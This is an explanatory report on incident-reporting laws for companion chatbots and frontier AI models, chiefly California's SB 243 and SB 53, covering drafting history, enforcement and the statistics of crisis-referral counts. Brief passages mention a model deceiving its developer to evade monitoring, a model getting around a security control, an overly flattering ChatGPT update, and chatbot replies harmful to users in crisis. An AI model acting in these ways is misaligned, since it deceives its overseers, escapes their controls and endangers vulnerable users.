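# Mandatory incident reporting for companion chatbots and frontier AI models

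## What is an AI incident report, and what makes one useful as evidence?

An AI incident report is a record of a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system that a company or person sends to an authority. Airlines, drug makers and employers have filed similar reports for decades, but the duty is new for chatbots and general-purpose AI models. California's governor signed two laws that impose it, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 and Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) on 13 October 2025. The European Union's AI Act also includes reporting duties, and several more US states passed their own laws in 2026.

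SB 243 addresses harm to people in long conversations with chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* traces the law to lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged children and teenagers to harm or kill themselves. Parents in those cases testified before state legislatures and the US Senate, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation. The law covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over many sessions. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature distinguished general-use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini from Replika and Character.ai, which are marketed as companions by their makers. But the law defines companion chatbots by what they can do, so it may also cover multipurpose assistants, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison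 of Chatbot Laws*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is about dangerous events involving the most capable models, and its opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Its central term, catastrophic risk, means roughly the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. Companies must report critical safety incidents, which include some events well below that scale.

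Companion chatbots and frontier models call for different evidence. Harm from chatbot conversations happens to one person at a time, in private, among a very large number of users, so the obvious thing to measure is how often it happens. Catastrophes from frontier models would be rare and large, so a yearly rate would mean little. A report of one would be useful for learning quickly what went wrong.

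### Who is who

A developer trains the model, which is the network that produces the text. The state laws on frontier AI apply to frontier developers, who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; a "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The EU uses the term provider, which under Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. The EU also uses the term deployer for an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital with an AI triage tool. The chatbot laws use the term operator, which in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) means whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user (the person typing) in the state.

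One company can hold several of these roles, or two companies can split them. Suppose a small firm sells a companion app but has never trained a model. The app sends each user message to a large company's model, along with a written persona and notes from earlier sessions, and displays the reply. The small firm is the operator, and the large company is the developer.

This split affects what each company can report. The small firm has the user's account and history, and a record of whether the app displayed a hotline number. The large company receives text from a business customer and may be unable to tell that two requests a week apart came from the same person. If that person dies, both firms will probably learn of it from a relative, a lawyer or a newspaper.

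In the EU, the split can also change who receives the report. A recital to the regulation that amended the AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive competence over most systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same corporate group (Council of the EU, 2026). Providers of such systems report serious incidents directly to the AI Office if the systems are high-risk, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A firm that built an identical product on another company's model would normally report to a national authority.

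### Why the existing evidence gives no rates

Most of what outsiders know about harm from AI comes from court filings, press reports, databases that volunteers compile largely from the press, and whatever companies choose to publish. These sources can establish that a kind of harm occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

The cases are selected, to begin with. A death becomes a lawsuit only if somebody finds the conversations, suspects a connection and persuades a lawyer to take the case. Journalists then write about the lawsuit, and volunteers enter the article in a database, so that three sources may all record the same few families. People whose relatives never unlock the phone leave no trace in any of them. Good outcomes go missing as well. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said that it had stopped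 them, for a time, from thinking about suicide. Nobody sues over a death that did not happen. (The 3% is what users reported about themselves, so it does not settle the balance either.)

Companies keep the chat logs on their own servers. A lawsuit may reveal one plaintiff's conversations, but it doesn't give researchers a sample of other users', which they would need to tell whether the exchanges in the complaint are unusual or typical.

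The number of people at risk is also unknown. Ten lawsuits could mean ten cases per million users or one per ten million. A Common Sense Media survey, which the Forum also cites, found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, but that figure includes both teenagers who tried one once and teenagers who talk to one every night. Even a good user count would not account for background risk. If an app had 20 million users, drawn from a population in which 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, about 2,000 of its users would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect. Some of them would have been talking to it that week. A longer list of cases does not show how much the app contributed beyond this background risk.

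Companies could supply the missing numbers, since they hold the logs and the user counts. But a company that publishes voluntarily chooses what to count, how to detect it, which months to cover and whether to publish again next year. The California Legislature gave inconsistent disclosure as a reason for SB 53, finding that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. That finding is plausible, but it is the Legislature's argument for its own bill, not a measurement.

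### Five tests

A little arithmetic shows what a count of incidents would need before it could yield a rate. Leaving false alarms aside,

*reported incidents = N × r × d × s*

where *N* is the amount of use (in users, conversations or hours), *r* is the true rate of incidents per unit of use, *d* is the share of incidents that the company detects, and *s* is the share of detected incidents that it treats as reportable and sends in. The quantity of interest is *r*. If the count doubles from one year to the next, the product may have become more dangerous, or it may have twice as many users, a better filter or a more cautious legal department.

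Three tests of an incident report follow from this: a clear case definition, reliable detection and a denominator. Two more tests matter even when nobody is trying to estimate a rate. The report should have enough detail to study cause, and people outside the company should have access to it. As an example, a hypothetical nineteen-year-old tells her companion app several times over three weeks that she would like to fall asleep and not wake up.

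A clear case definition lets two people who read the same conversation agree on whether it counts. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that SB 243 refers to "suicidal ideation" without defining it, so one operator could count the young woman's remark and another could leave it out, both in good faith.

Detection is reliable when the company knows its error rates, preferably from testing on conversations that clinicians have labelled by hand. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" misses a user who expresses suicidal thoughts in other words, while a looser filter catches her but also flags many song lyrics. Detection is harder with frontier models, because one kind of critical safety incident under SB 53 is a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring, and the failure to detect this may be part of the incident.

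The denominator is the number of users, conversations or hours by which the incident count is divided. If 50,000 people are flagged in a year, that is one user in twenty at a service with a million users, but one in two thousand at a service with 100 million. The choice of unit also matters, because if the danger lies in very long conversations, a rate per user will hide it, while a rate per hour may not.

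An investigator studying cause needs the sequence of events: what the user wrote, what the system replied, over what period, which model version and safeguards were active, and what happened to the user afterwards. An entry that reads "one referral issued" would not show whether the chatbot's replies had worsened the user's distress, eased it or made no difference. Even a fully detailed report on one case seldom proves causation, because that requires comparing the user with similar users who came to no harm.

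Access means that someone with no stake in the answer can check it. That person could be a regulator, an auditor or a vetted researcher, so access doesn't require publication. If only the company can open her conversation, everyone else has to take its word that the hotline number appeared on her screen. Detail, access and detection all reduce privacy. The Forum warns that operators may have to monitor chats and keep sensitive mental health data to find people at risk.

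### Totals and single events, duties and invitations

The chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington require operators to report one yearly total of their crisis referrals, which are notices that direct users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a hotline or similar service. SB 53, its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and the EU AI Act instead require a separate report on each event.

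A total could be used to calculate a rate if it came with a denominator, but it gives no details of individual cases and arrives late. The first SB 243 reports are due from July 2027 and cover the preceding calendar year, so a referral made in January 2026 will reach the state about eighteen months later. Reports of single events serve a different purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first aim of the EU duty, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns as they form, and accountability as the second. Authorities can also add up single reports, and California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The accuracy of these totals depends on how well incidents are detected.

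A reporting threshold is the kind or amount of harm at which the duty to report begins, and every threshold excludes some events. A threshold set at actual injury excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused reportable harm but did not. For example, a model might get around a security control, and an engineer might happen to notice before it does any damage. Near misses are usually more common than disasters and can have the same causes, so when they go unreported, investigators lose much of the material they could learn from.

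California's SB 53 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. It is "encouraged, but not required" to report those involving its other models, and members of the public may also submit reports. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies that look hardest for problems appear to have the most, and a careless company that reports nothing looks the same as a safe one. A legal duty, which California backs with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the company is still the first to judge whether an event meets the definition.

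### The main laws and their dates

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with new companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 but lists only eleven. All of these laws require a crisis protocol. The table below includes Oregon and Washington because their laws also require operators to publish referral counts. It also includes a second California chatbot law, *SB 1119* (2026). A California State Senate press release lists an incident reporting mechanism under the Attorney General as part of the bill, but the official summary of the enacted law does not mention one.

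The New York and Illinois entries follow two summaries by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The starting date of the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems in the EU is unsettled. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026, but the same amending regulation postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Until those obligations apply, the reporting duty may have little practical effect. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general models, have a separate reporting duty with an earlier starting date.

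| Law | Who reports | To whom | Form | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly total | 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbot operators | Mechanism under the Attorney General, according to the Senate press release | Incident reports | 1 July 2027 for the law's main duties |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Companion chatbot operators | The public, on a website | Yearly total | Law in effect 1 January 2027; report due by 31 December each year |
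| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbot operators | The public, on a website and in the app | Yearly total | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Single events | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Single events | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | Single events | 1 January 2027 |
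| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | Single events | 2 August 2026, or in practice 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI Office | Single events | 2 August 2025 |

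## What must companion chatbot operators report under California's SB 243?

SB 243 added sections 22601 to 22606 to California's Business and Professions Code. Section 22603 requires operators to report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The definitions in section 22601 and the crisis protocol in section 22602 determine which referrals are counted.

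### Which chatbots and operators the law covers

Whether a system counts as a companion chatbot under SB 243 depends partly on whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition does not mention marketing. It excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis of source material, internal research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third exclusion covers stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant, if they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce replies likely to cause an emotional response.

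None of these exclusions fits a general assistant such as ChatGPT. People use it for company as well as for writing code and summarising documents, so the word "only" in the first exclusion probably keeps it within the law. The legislative analysis that contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.ai was describing how companies sell their products, so it doesn't conflict with this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) drew the same contrast but called the inclusion of general-purpose models "essential". As evidence that people form attachments to these models, the committee cited a newspaper profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. It also cited a 2025 update that OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, partly reversed after four days because the chatbot had become too flattering.

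Opponents read the definition the same way. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained after the final amendments that the bill still included general-purpose models. It asked whether a model that runs a mock job interview meets a user's social needs, and whether a model that can draw on earlier queries is sustaining a relationship. The committee had answered both questions in July. It took the term "social needs" from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who used it for the belonging people find in friends, partners and family, and it thought an interview tool would not normally qualify. It also thought that memory of earlier conversations is what allows a chatbot to build a bond.

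The law therefore very probably covers ChatGPT, Gemini and similar assistants. A company could still argue that its assistant is not "capable" of meeting social needs in the law's sense because the company trained it to discourage attachment. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the assistant's design and how much to give the way people use it.

Unlike the frontier AI laws, SB 243 has no computing or revenue threshold for operators, so a hobbyist with a few hundred Californian users has the same reporting duty as OpenAI.

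### How a conversation becomes part of the count

Under section 22602, an operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to crisis services if they express any of these. The protocol applies to adults as well as minors, and the operator must publish details of it online. A 2026 analysis of SB 1119 for the California Legislature restated the duty as existing law.

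Under SB 243, a chatbot may show the hotline number and continue the conversation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the protocol in the July 2025 version of the bill included "immediate interruption of the interaction", but neither that version nor the enacted law requires this.

Only what the user writes triggers a referral. If a chatbot brings up suicide with someone who has not mentioned it, the operator has a problem under the protocol but no referral to count.

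The law does not define a notification, and the total can vary several-fold depending on the definition used. Suppose the nineteen-year-old in the earlier example tells her companion app in six messages, spread over four evenings, that she would like to fall asleep and not wake up. An operator that displays a hotline number after every flagged message would issue six notifications, while one that displays it once an evening would issue four. An operator that suppresses repeats for a month would issue only one, but at greater legal risk, because the law calls for a notification whenever a user expresses suicidal ideation. The phrase "number of times" suggests a count of notices rather than people, so the state could not distinguish six notices sent to one user from one notice sent to each of six users.

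It is also unclear what form a notification must take. A pop-up window with a hotline number surely counts, but a number that the model includes in a sympathetic reply may or may not. An operator whose software logs only pop-ups would not report numbers given in replies.

Section 22603 also does not specify whether the count covers only California or the whole world. The definition of an operator mentions users in the state, but the reporting item has no geographical limit. One operator might include every referral it issued anywhere, while another might exclude a notice to a user in Texas because it was not issued "pursuant to" a California statute. Roughly one American in nine lives in California, so even a US total could be about nine times the state figure.

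An operator's report must describe its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation by users, but it is unclear whether "remove" refers to a message, a chatbot character or the user's account. The report must also describe protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, this would rule out even a kind and sensible reply, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to direct the user to help. Operators will probably read it as a ban on harmful replies. The law sets no length or format for either description.

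### Which year the first report covers

The reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027, and operators must count the referral notifications they issued in "the preceding calendar year". A report sent on that date covers 1 January to 31 December 2026, a period that is almost over as of early December 2026. An operator that hasn't logged its notifications since January would have to reconstruct the count from stored conversations, if it still has them. A service that opened in October 2026 would report three months of referrals as its annual figure, since the law doesn't require operators to state how long a service was running.

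Section 22603 starts the annual reporting duty on 1 July 2027 but sets no deadline. An operator that filed its first report in March 2028 might argue that it had met the duty. That report would cover 2027, the preceding calendar year, so the operator would never report the figure for 2026. The more natural reading is that the first report is due on 1 July 2027 or soon afterwards, but the Legislature could have avoided the question by naming a due date.

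### The word "only"

Section 22603(b) bars operators from including identifiers or personal information about users in the report. The report must also "include only the information listed" in the preceding subdivision, which rules out some information that isn't personal. For example, the list doesn't include an operator's total number of users, so an operator can't give that number in the official report to put its referral count in proportion.

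An operator could publish its user total on its website, because the clause governs only the report to the state. But anyone calculating a rate would have to combine numbers from two places and trust that both covered the same users and months.

The list omits deaths, suicide attempts and other injuries, as well as the number of users, their ages, and anything the chatbots wrote. Operators do not have to report how many suicidal users their systems missed, or how many users who were not suicidal received a hotline number. Some of this might fit into the protocol descriptions. For example, a description of how an operator detects suicidal ideation could reasonably include its filter's error rate. But the law does not require that, and a cautious lawyer would cite the word "only" as a reason to leave it out.

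The law's one sentence on detection requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't define "evidence-based" or name a standard. Clinicians usually measure suicidal ideation by asking a patient structured questions. A chatbot operator is more likely to run a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, over the conversation. Testing the classifier on conversations that clinicians have labelled would be a sensible way to comply, but an operator might also claim that a list of keywords taken from a published article is evidence-based. Operators don't have to report the results of these measurements, because the number they must report is a count of notifications.

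### What the earlier versions asked for

The mismatch between what operators must measure and what they must report arose during drafting. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces each version of the bill, and the reporting and audit provisions changed as follows.

| Version | Counts that operators would report | Recipient | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Suicidal ideation detected in minors; suicide attempts and deaths among those minors; times a chatbot brought up suicide | Department of Health Care Services | Regular third-party audits |
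| 24 March | Suicidal ideation detected in minors; times a chatbot brought up suicide | Department of Health Care Services | Regular third-party audits |
| 28 March | Suicidal ideation detected in users of any age; times a chatbot brought up suicide | Department of Health Care Services | Regular third-party audits |
| 21 April | As on 28 March | Office of Suicide Prevention | Regular third-party audits |
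| 3 July | As on 28 March | Office of Suicide Prevention | Regular independent audits, with a public summary |
| 4 September, later enacted | Crisis referral notifications | Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |

The January draft would have required operators to report how often a minor whose suicidal ideation they had detected "attempted suicide" or "died by suicide". These outcomes matter most, but operators would seldom have known about them, because they usually can't tell a user who has died from one who has stopped logging in. Whatever the reason they were dropped in March, the two counts would probably have been badly incomplete. Public agencies are better placed to collect such figures. A Senate Health Committee analysis, also reproduced by CalMatters, describes a state pilot in ten counties that tested ways of making youth suicides and attempts reportable.

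Some of the later changes strengthened the bill. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) noted that the bill gave the Department of Health Care Services no instructions about what to do with the reports. It suggested a different recipient and recommended independent auditors. The April amendment switched the recipient to the Office of Suicide Prevention and required it to post the data online. By July the bill would have required an operator to "submit its companion chatbot platform to regular audits by an independent third party".

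The amendment of 4 September removed that duty and both remaining counts, so operators would no longer report how often they had "detected exhibitions of suicidal ideation by users". The new referral count partly replaces that figure. The two numbers are equal if an operator sends a notice at every detection, but the referral count omits cases where the operator flags a message and decides not to send a notice. The July version would have included those cases in the figures reported to the state.

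The enacted law has no replacement for the other count in the July version, which would have shown how often a chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide. This was the only figure in that version about the product's behaviour. A high number of suicidal users might mean only that an app attracts unhappy people, whereas frequent mentions of suicide initiated by the chatbot would point to a fault in the app. The enacted law requires operators to report their protocol against such replies, but the state will not learn how often chatbots still give them.

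The same amendment added the sentence about evidence-based methods, which regulates how operators measure suicidal ideation, and removed the requirement to report that measurement. The "only" clause has been in the bill since January. Its wording has not changed, but it became stricter because the list it refers to got shorter.

### Why the bill changed, and why supporters left

The published explanation closest to the author's reasons concerns free speech. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) warned in July that the reporting section might violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Its main precedent was *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 federal appeals court decision about a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court held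 that the law compelled speech based on its content. Such a law is constitutional only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose, and the court found that the state had less burdensome options.

Like that law, SB 243 made companies identify and count a particular kind of expression. But the committee also noted that SB 243 asked for less information, did not require operators to define controversial categories, and concerned suicide risk rather than political opinion. Still, it recorded that Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, was interested in narrowing the reporting section to fit the court's decision.

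The September text is consistent with that aim. A count of notices describes the operator's own actions, so operators no longer have to characterise what users or chatbots said. This explanation is an inference, because Padilla's statement in the bill analyses explains why he wanted a law but does not discuss the removal of the two counts. Concern about compelled speech might explain the new count, but it is a weaker reason for abolishing audits and does not explain the delay until July 2027.

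The industry coalition led by TechNet argued that annual reports and audits would be expensive for general-purpose models "without a significant risk reduction or benefit to users". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was unpersuaded. It noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect self-harm and refer users to crisis services, and thought it reasonable to assume that they also tracked how often this happened. It conceded that audits might cost money but said they would keep companies from "grading their own homework". The committee's point about reporting costs is convincing for the largest companies, but less so for a small operator with no such system. The committee also did not estimate what an audit would cost either kind of firm.

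Built In, a technology news site, says that lawmakers removed the audit requirement and other strict measures after negotiations. The legislative record suggests that the amendments addressed at least some of the industry's objections. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), a floor analysis of the September text, still quoted TechNet's complaint about reporting and audits, but a revised edition quoted only TechNet's objections to the bill's definition and to private lawsuits.

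The revised edition of the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) states that the amendments replaced third-party audits with self-reporting. This description is generous, because the July version already required self-reporting, with audits to check compliance.

State workload doesn't explain the delay either. Senate staff had called the cost of collecting the data unknown and potentially significant. But in August, when the bill still required both counts, the Department of Public Health told the Assembly that its existing staff could do the work.

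Several supporters withdrew their support for the bill at this point, including Tech Oversight California, Common Sense Media and the state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, according to Wolffe's Sacramento Bee article, *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. The Tech Oversight Project gave four reasons in a letter quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis. The two about reporting were the loss of independent audits and what it called an "unacceptably long" wait for reporting to start. The other two were weaker notices and protections for minors, and the new exemptions for video games and smart speakers.

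The letter slightly overstates the smart speaker exclusion by implying that it covers every Alexa device. A speaker that remembers its user and sustains a relationship would not be excluded. The letter accurately describes the amendments on audits and timing.

The California State Association of Psychiatrists continued to support the bill. In its letter of support, which the Senate's final analysis quoted, the association singled out the duty to report suicidal ideation "detected among minor users". By then the bill had no such duty. The required count had covered users of all ages since March, and the September amendment had removed it. The amended bill went to the floor without another committee hearing, and both houses had passed the final text by 11 September.

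### Who can enforce the duty to report

SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. Under section 22605, a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained that the injury must be concrete and personal to the plaintiff, so a purely procedural breach would not support a claim. As an example of a valid case, the committee described a user who did not receive a required crisis referral and then had a mental health episode.

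It is much harder to sue over a missing annual report. If a man's son died after months of talking to a chatbot whose operator had never filed one, the father would have to show that this failure caused the harm, perhaps because he would have read the published figure and taken the phone away. Few courts would accept that argument. A suicide researcher might claim to be injured by the lack of data, and federal courts have sometimes treated being denied information that the law requires to be disclosed as an injury, notably in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). It is uncertain whether a California court would apply that reasoning here.

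The father would have a better claim if the chatbot had failed to refer his son to a hotline. His lawyers could then demand the conversation logs and would have little use for the operator's yearly total. Private lawsuits may therefore make operators take referrals seriously but do almost nothing to make them report.

TechNet wanted a single public enforcer, such as the Attorney General, to replace private lawsuits so that companies would not face claims over trivial faults. A public enforcer would also suit the reporting duty, because it could act without finding someone injured by a reporting failure. The Legislature kept the private lawsuits and named no public enforcer in the new chapter.

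Prosecutors may also be able to enforce SB 243 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which the Assembly Committee on Judiciary listed among the existing laws relevant to the bill. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, and courts allow plaintiffs to base a claim on the violation of another law. The Attorney General and district attorneys can bring such claims without proving that anyone was injured, and can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Section 22606 makes SB 243's remedies cumulative with those in other laws, which seems to permit these claims.

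The committee did not discuss using the Unfair Competition Law against an operator that fails to file. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the failure is an unlawful business practice, and one missing report might count as a single violation. A $2,500 penalty would mean little to a large company, but an injunction ordering it to file would matter more.

The Office of Suicide Prevention is poorly equipped to act on its own. Its existing public health work consists of advising local agencies, circulating data and reporting on progress in reducing suicide. SB 243 also requires it to post the reported data, but gives it no express power to investigate operators, correct their figures or fine them. A standard form could settle many of the open questions about the count, such as whether to include users outside California and whether a hotline number within a chatbot's reply counts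 as a notification. Most operators would probably follow such a form, but SB 243 does not require the Office to produce one, and the Office might struggle to enforce it without an express power to make rules.

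## What can a yearly count of crisis referrals show?

A standard form from the Office of Suicide Prevention could make operators count notices in the same way, but the totals would still be hard to interpret. An operator issues a notice only after its software classifies something the user wrote as an expression of suicidal thoughts, and the software makes mistakes. The yearly count therefore depends on the software as much as on the users.

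Detectors also differ between companies. *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later chatbot bill, quotes an OpenAI moderation policy that lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human review. A small operator may have only a list of keywords.

### How the filter affects the count

Epidemiologists describe a test of this kind with four terms. Prevalence is the share of users who really do express suicidal thoughts in a given period. Sensitivity is the share of those users whom the filter flags, and specificity is the share of all other users whom it correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are true cases. The number of flagged users is

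*flagged users = users × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]*

The first product in the brackets gives the true cases and the second gives the false alarms, which the simpler formula at the start of this report left out. Multiplying the result by the average number of notices per flagged user gives the number of referrals.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500 people, express suicidal thoughts. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% flags 1,350 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flagged users are true cases.

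If the engineers raise the specificity to 99.9% without losing any sensitivity, the false alarms drop to about 999 and the total to about 2,349. The count falls almost fivefold, although the number of users in distress and the number of them the filter finds stay the same.

The table compares this with other changes to the same service. Each later row differs from the first in one way, and the service sends one notice per flagged user in every row except the last.

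| Change | Users expressing suicidal thoughts | Flagged users | True cases among flagged users | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (specificity 99%) | 1,500 | 11,335 | 12% | 11,335 |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 1,500 | 2,349 | 57% | 2,349 |
| Suicidal thoughts become twice as common | 3,000 | 12,670 | 21% | 12,670 |
| Looser filter: sensitivity 95%, specificity 98% | 1,500 | 21,395 | 7% | 21,395 |
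| Half as many users again | 2,250 | 17,003 | 12% | 17,003 |
| Three notices per flagged user | 1,500 | 11,335 | 12% | 34,005 |

When distress doubles, the count rises by only 12%, even though this is the change a public health office would most want to know about. Growth in users, a looser filter and repeated notices each raise the count much more.

The looser filter finds 75 more of the 1,500 suicidal users but raises 9,985 more false alarms. An operator could reasonably accept that trade, because failing to show a hotline number to someone who needs it might lead to a death, while showing it unnecessarily only irritates a user for a moment. So a careful operator may well report a total that consists mostly of false alarms. Companies tend to be stricter when a mistake would do more damage. For example, OpenAI has both automated systems and trained reviewers check a case before ChatGPT alerts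 a "trusted contact" whom an adult user has nominated.

In principle, an analyst who knew the number of users could work backwards from the count to the prevalence:

*prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

With 11,335 flagged users in a million, the formula returns the true prevalence of 0.15%. But the result is extremely sensitive to the specificity figure. If the true specificity were 99.1% and the analyst believed it was 99%, the formula would give about 0.04%, roughly a quarter of the real prevalence. Even a test on 10,000 non-suicidal users, each checked by hand, would estimate specificity with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the mistake in this example. An SB 243 report will contain the count but none of the other figures the formula needs.

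False alarms accumulate over a year. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of users every week, and its errors fell on people at random, about 41% of users would receive at least one unneeded notice within a year. Real errors probably affect the same people repeatedly (someone writing a crime novel might trigger the filter every week), so the true share would be lower, but the repeated notices would still add to the yearly total.

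### What OpenAI has estimated

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into both groups. As a share of messages, the estimates were 0.05% for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% for signs of psychosis or mania.

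To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and measured how often the conversations occurred in real traffic. The announcement does not give the sample size or the error rates. It warns that small differences in how such rare conversations are measured can change the results significantly, and that later estimates may not be comparable. A footnote compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

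A filter with a specificity of 99.85% would flag 0.15% of users even if none of them were suicidal. OpenAI may have corrected for this, and the flagged conversations were probably not all false alarms. But without the error rates, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 0.15% consists of true cases.

The estimate also covers fewer people than SB 243 does. The nineteen-year-old who would like to fall asleep and not wake up has mentioned no plan, so she is probably not counted in the 0.15%, although her messages might be counted in the 0.05%. The law's referral duty does not depend on a plan, so it may apply to more than 0.15% of users in a week, and to a larger share over a year.

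Reporters and officials have since applied the same percentages to growing audiences. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a figure of 560,000 weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania, which implies an audience of 800 million and a suicide figure of 1.2 million. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used 900 million users and got 1.35 million. ChatGPT's claimed audience was over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which would raise the suicide figure to 1.5 million. The suicide figure has grown by a quarter without any new measurement of how many users are suicidal.

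OpenAI's later figures measure how its models reply. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These figures come from the company's own tests and don't measure how many real users need help.

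### How well chatbots detect and refer

Most public tests measure something close to sensitivity, because researchers write or collect crisis messages and see how the chatbot handles them. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) selected 2,252 inputs covering six kinds of crisis from more than 239,000 in 12 public mental health datasets. It tested three language models on classifying them and examined the replies of five. Several models were generally reliable when a user disclosed a crisis explicitly, but a "non-negligible" share of replies were inappropriate or harmful, especially on self-harm and suicidal ideation. Because the inputs all came from mental health datasets, the study can't show how often the same classifiers would raise false alarms among people asking for recipes or homework help, who make up most of a general assistant's users.

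A chatbot can recognise a crisis without referring the user to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of the conversations, together with a list of what a good reply should contain. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis and 70.3% of those for pointing the user to help. When a model met every recognition criterion in a conversation, it still missed at least one of the specified steps towards help 35.3% of the time. In most of those conversations the model offered some route to a human being, but in 5.5% of them it never did.

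If an operator counts hotline numbers in the model's replies, such an omission would lower the total even though the model had detected the crisis. Notices per flagged user in the formula would fall below one.

*DistressBench* has its own measurement problems. The researchers used three language models for scoring, after checking them against clinicians on 75 conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another on only about three quarters of the judgements about recognition. The researchers gave the models they were testing a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the results may not carry over to a service where a separate program displays a hotline pop-up.

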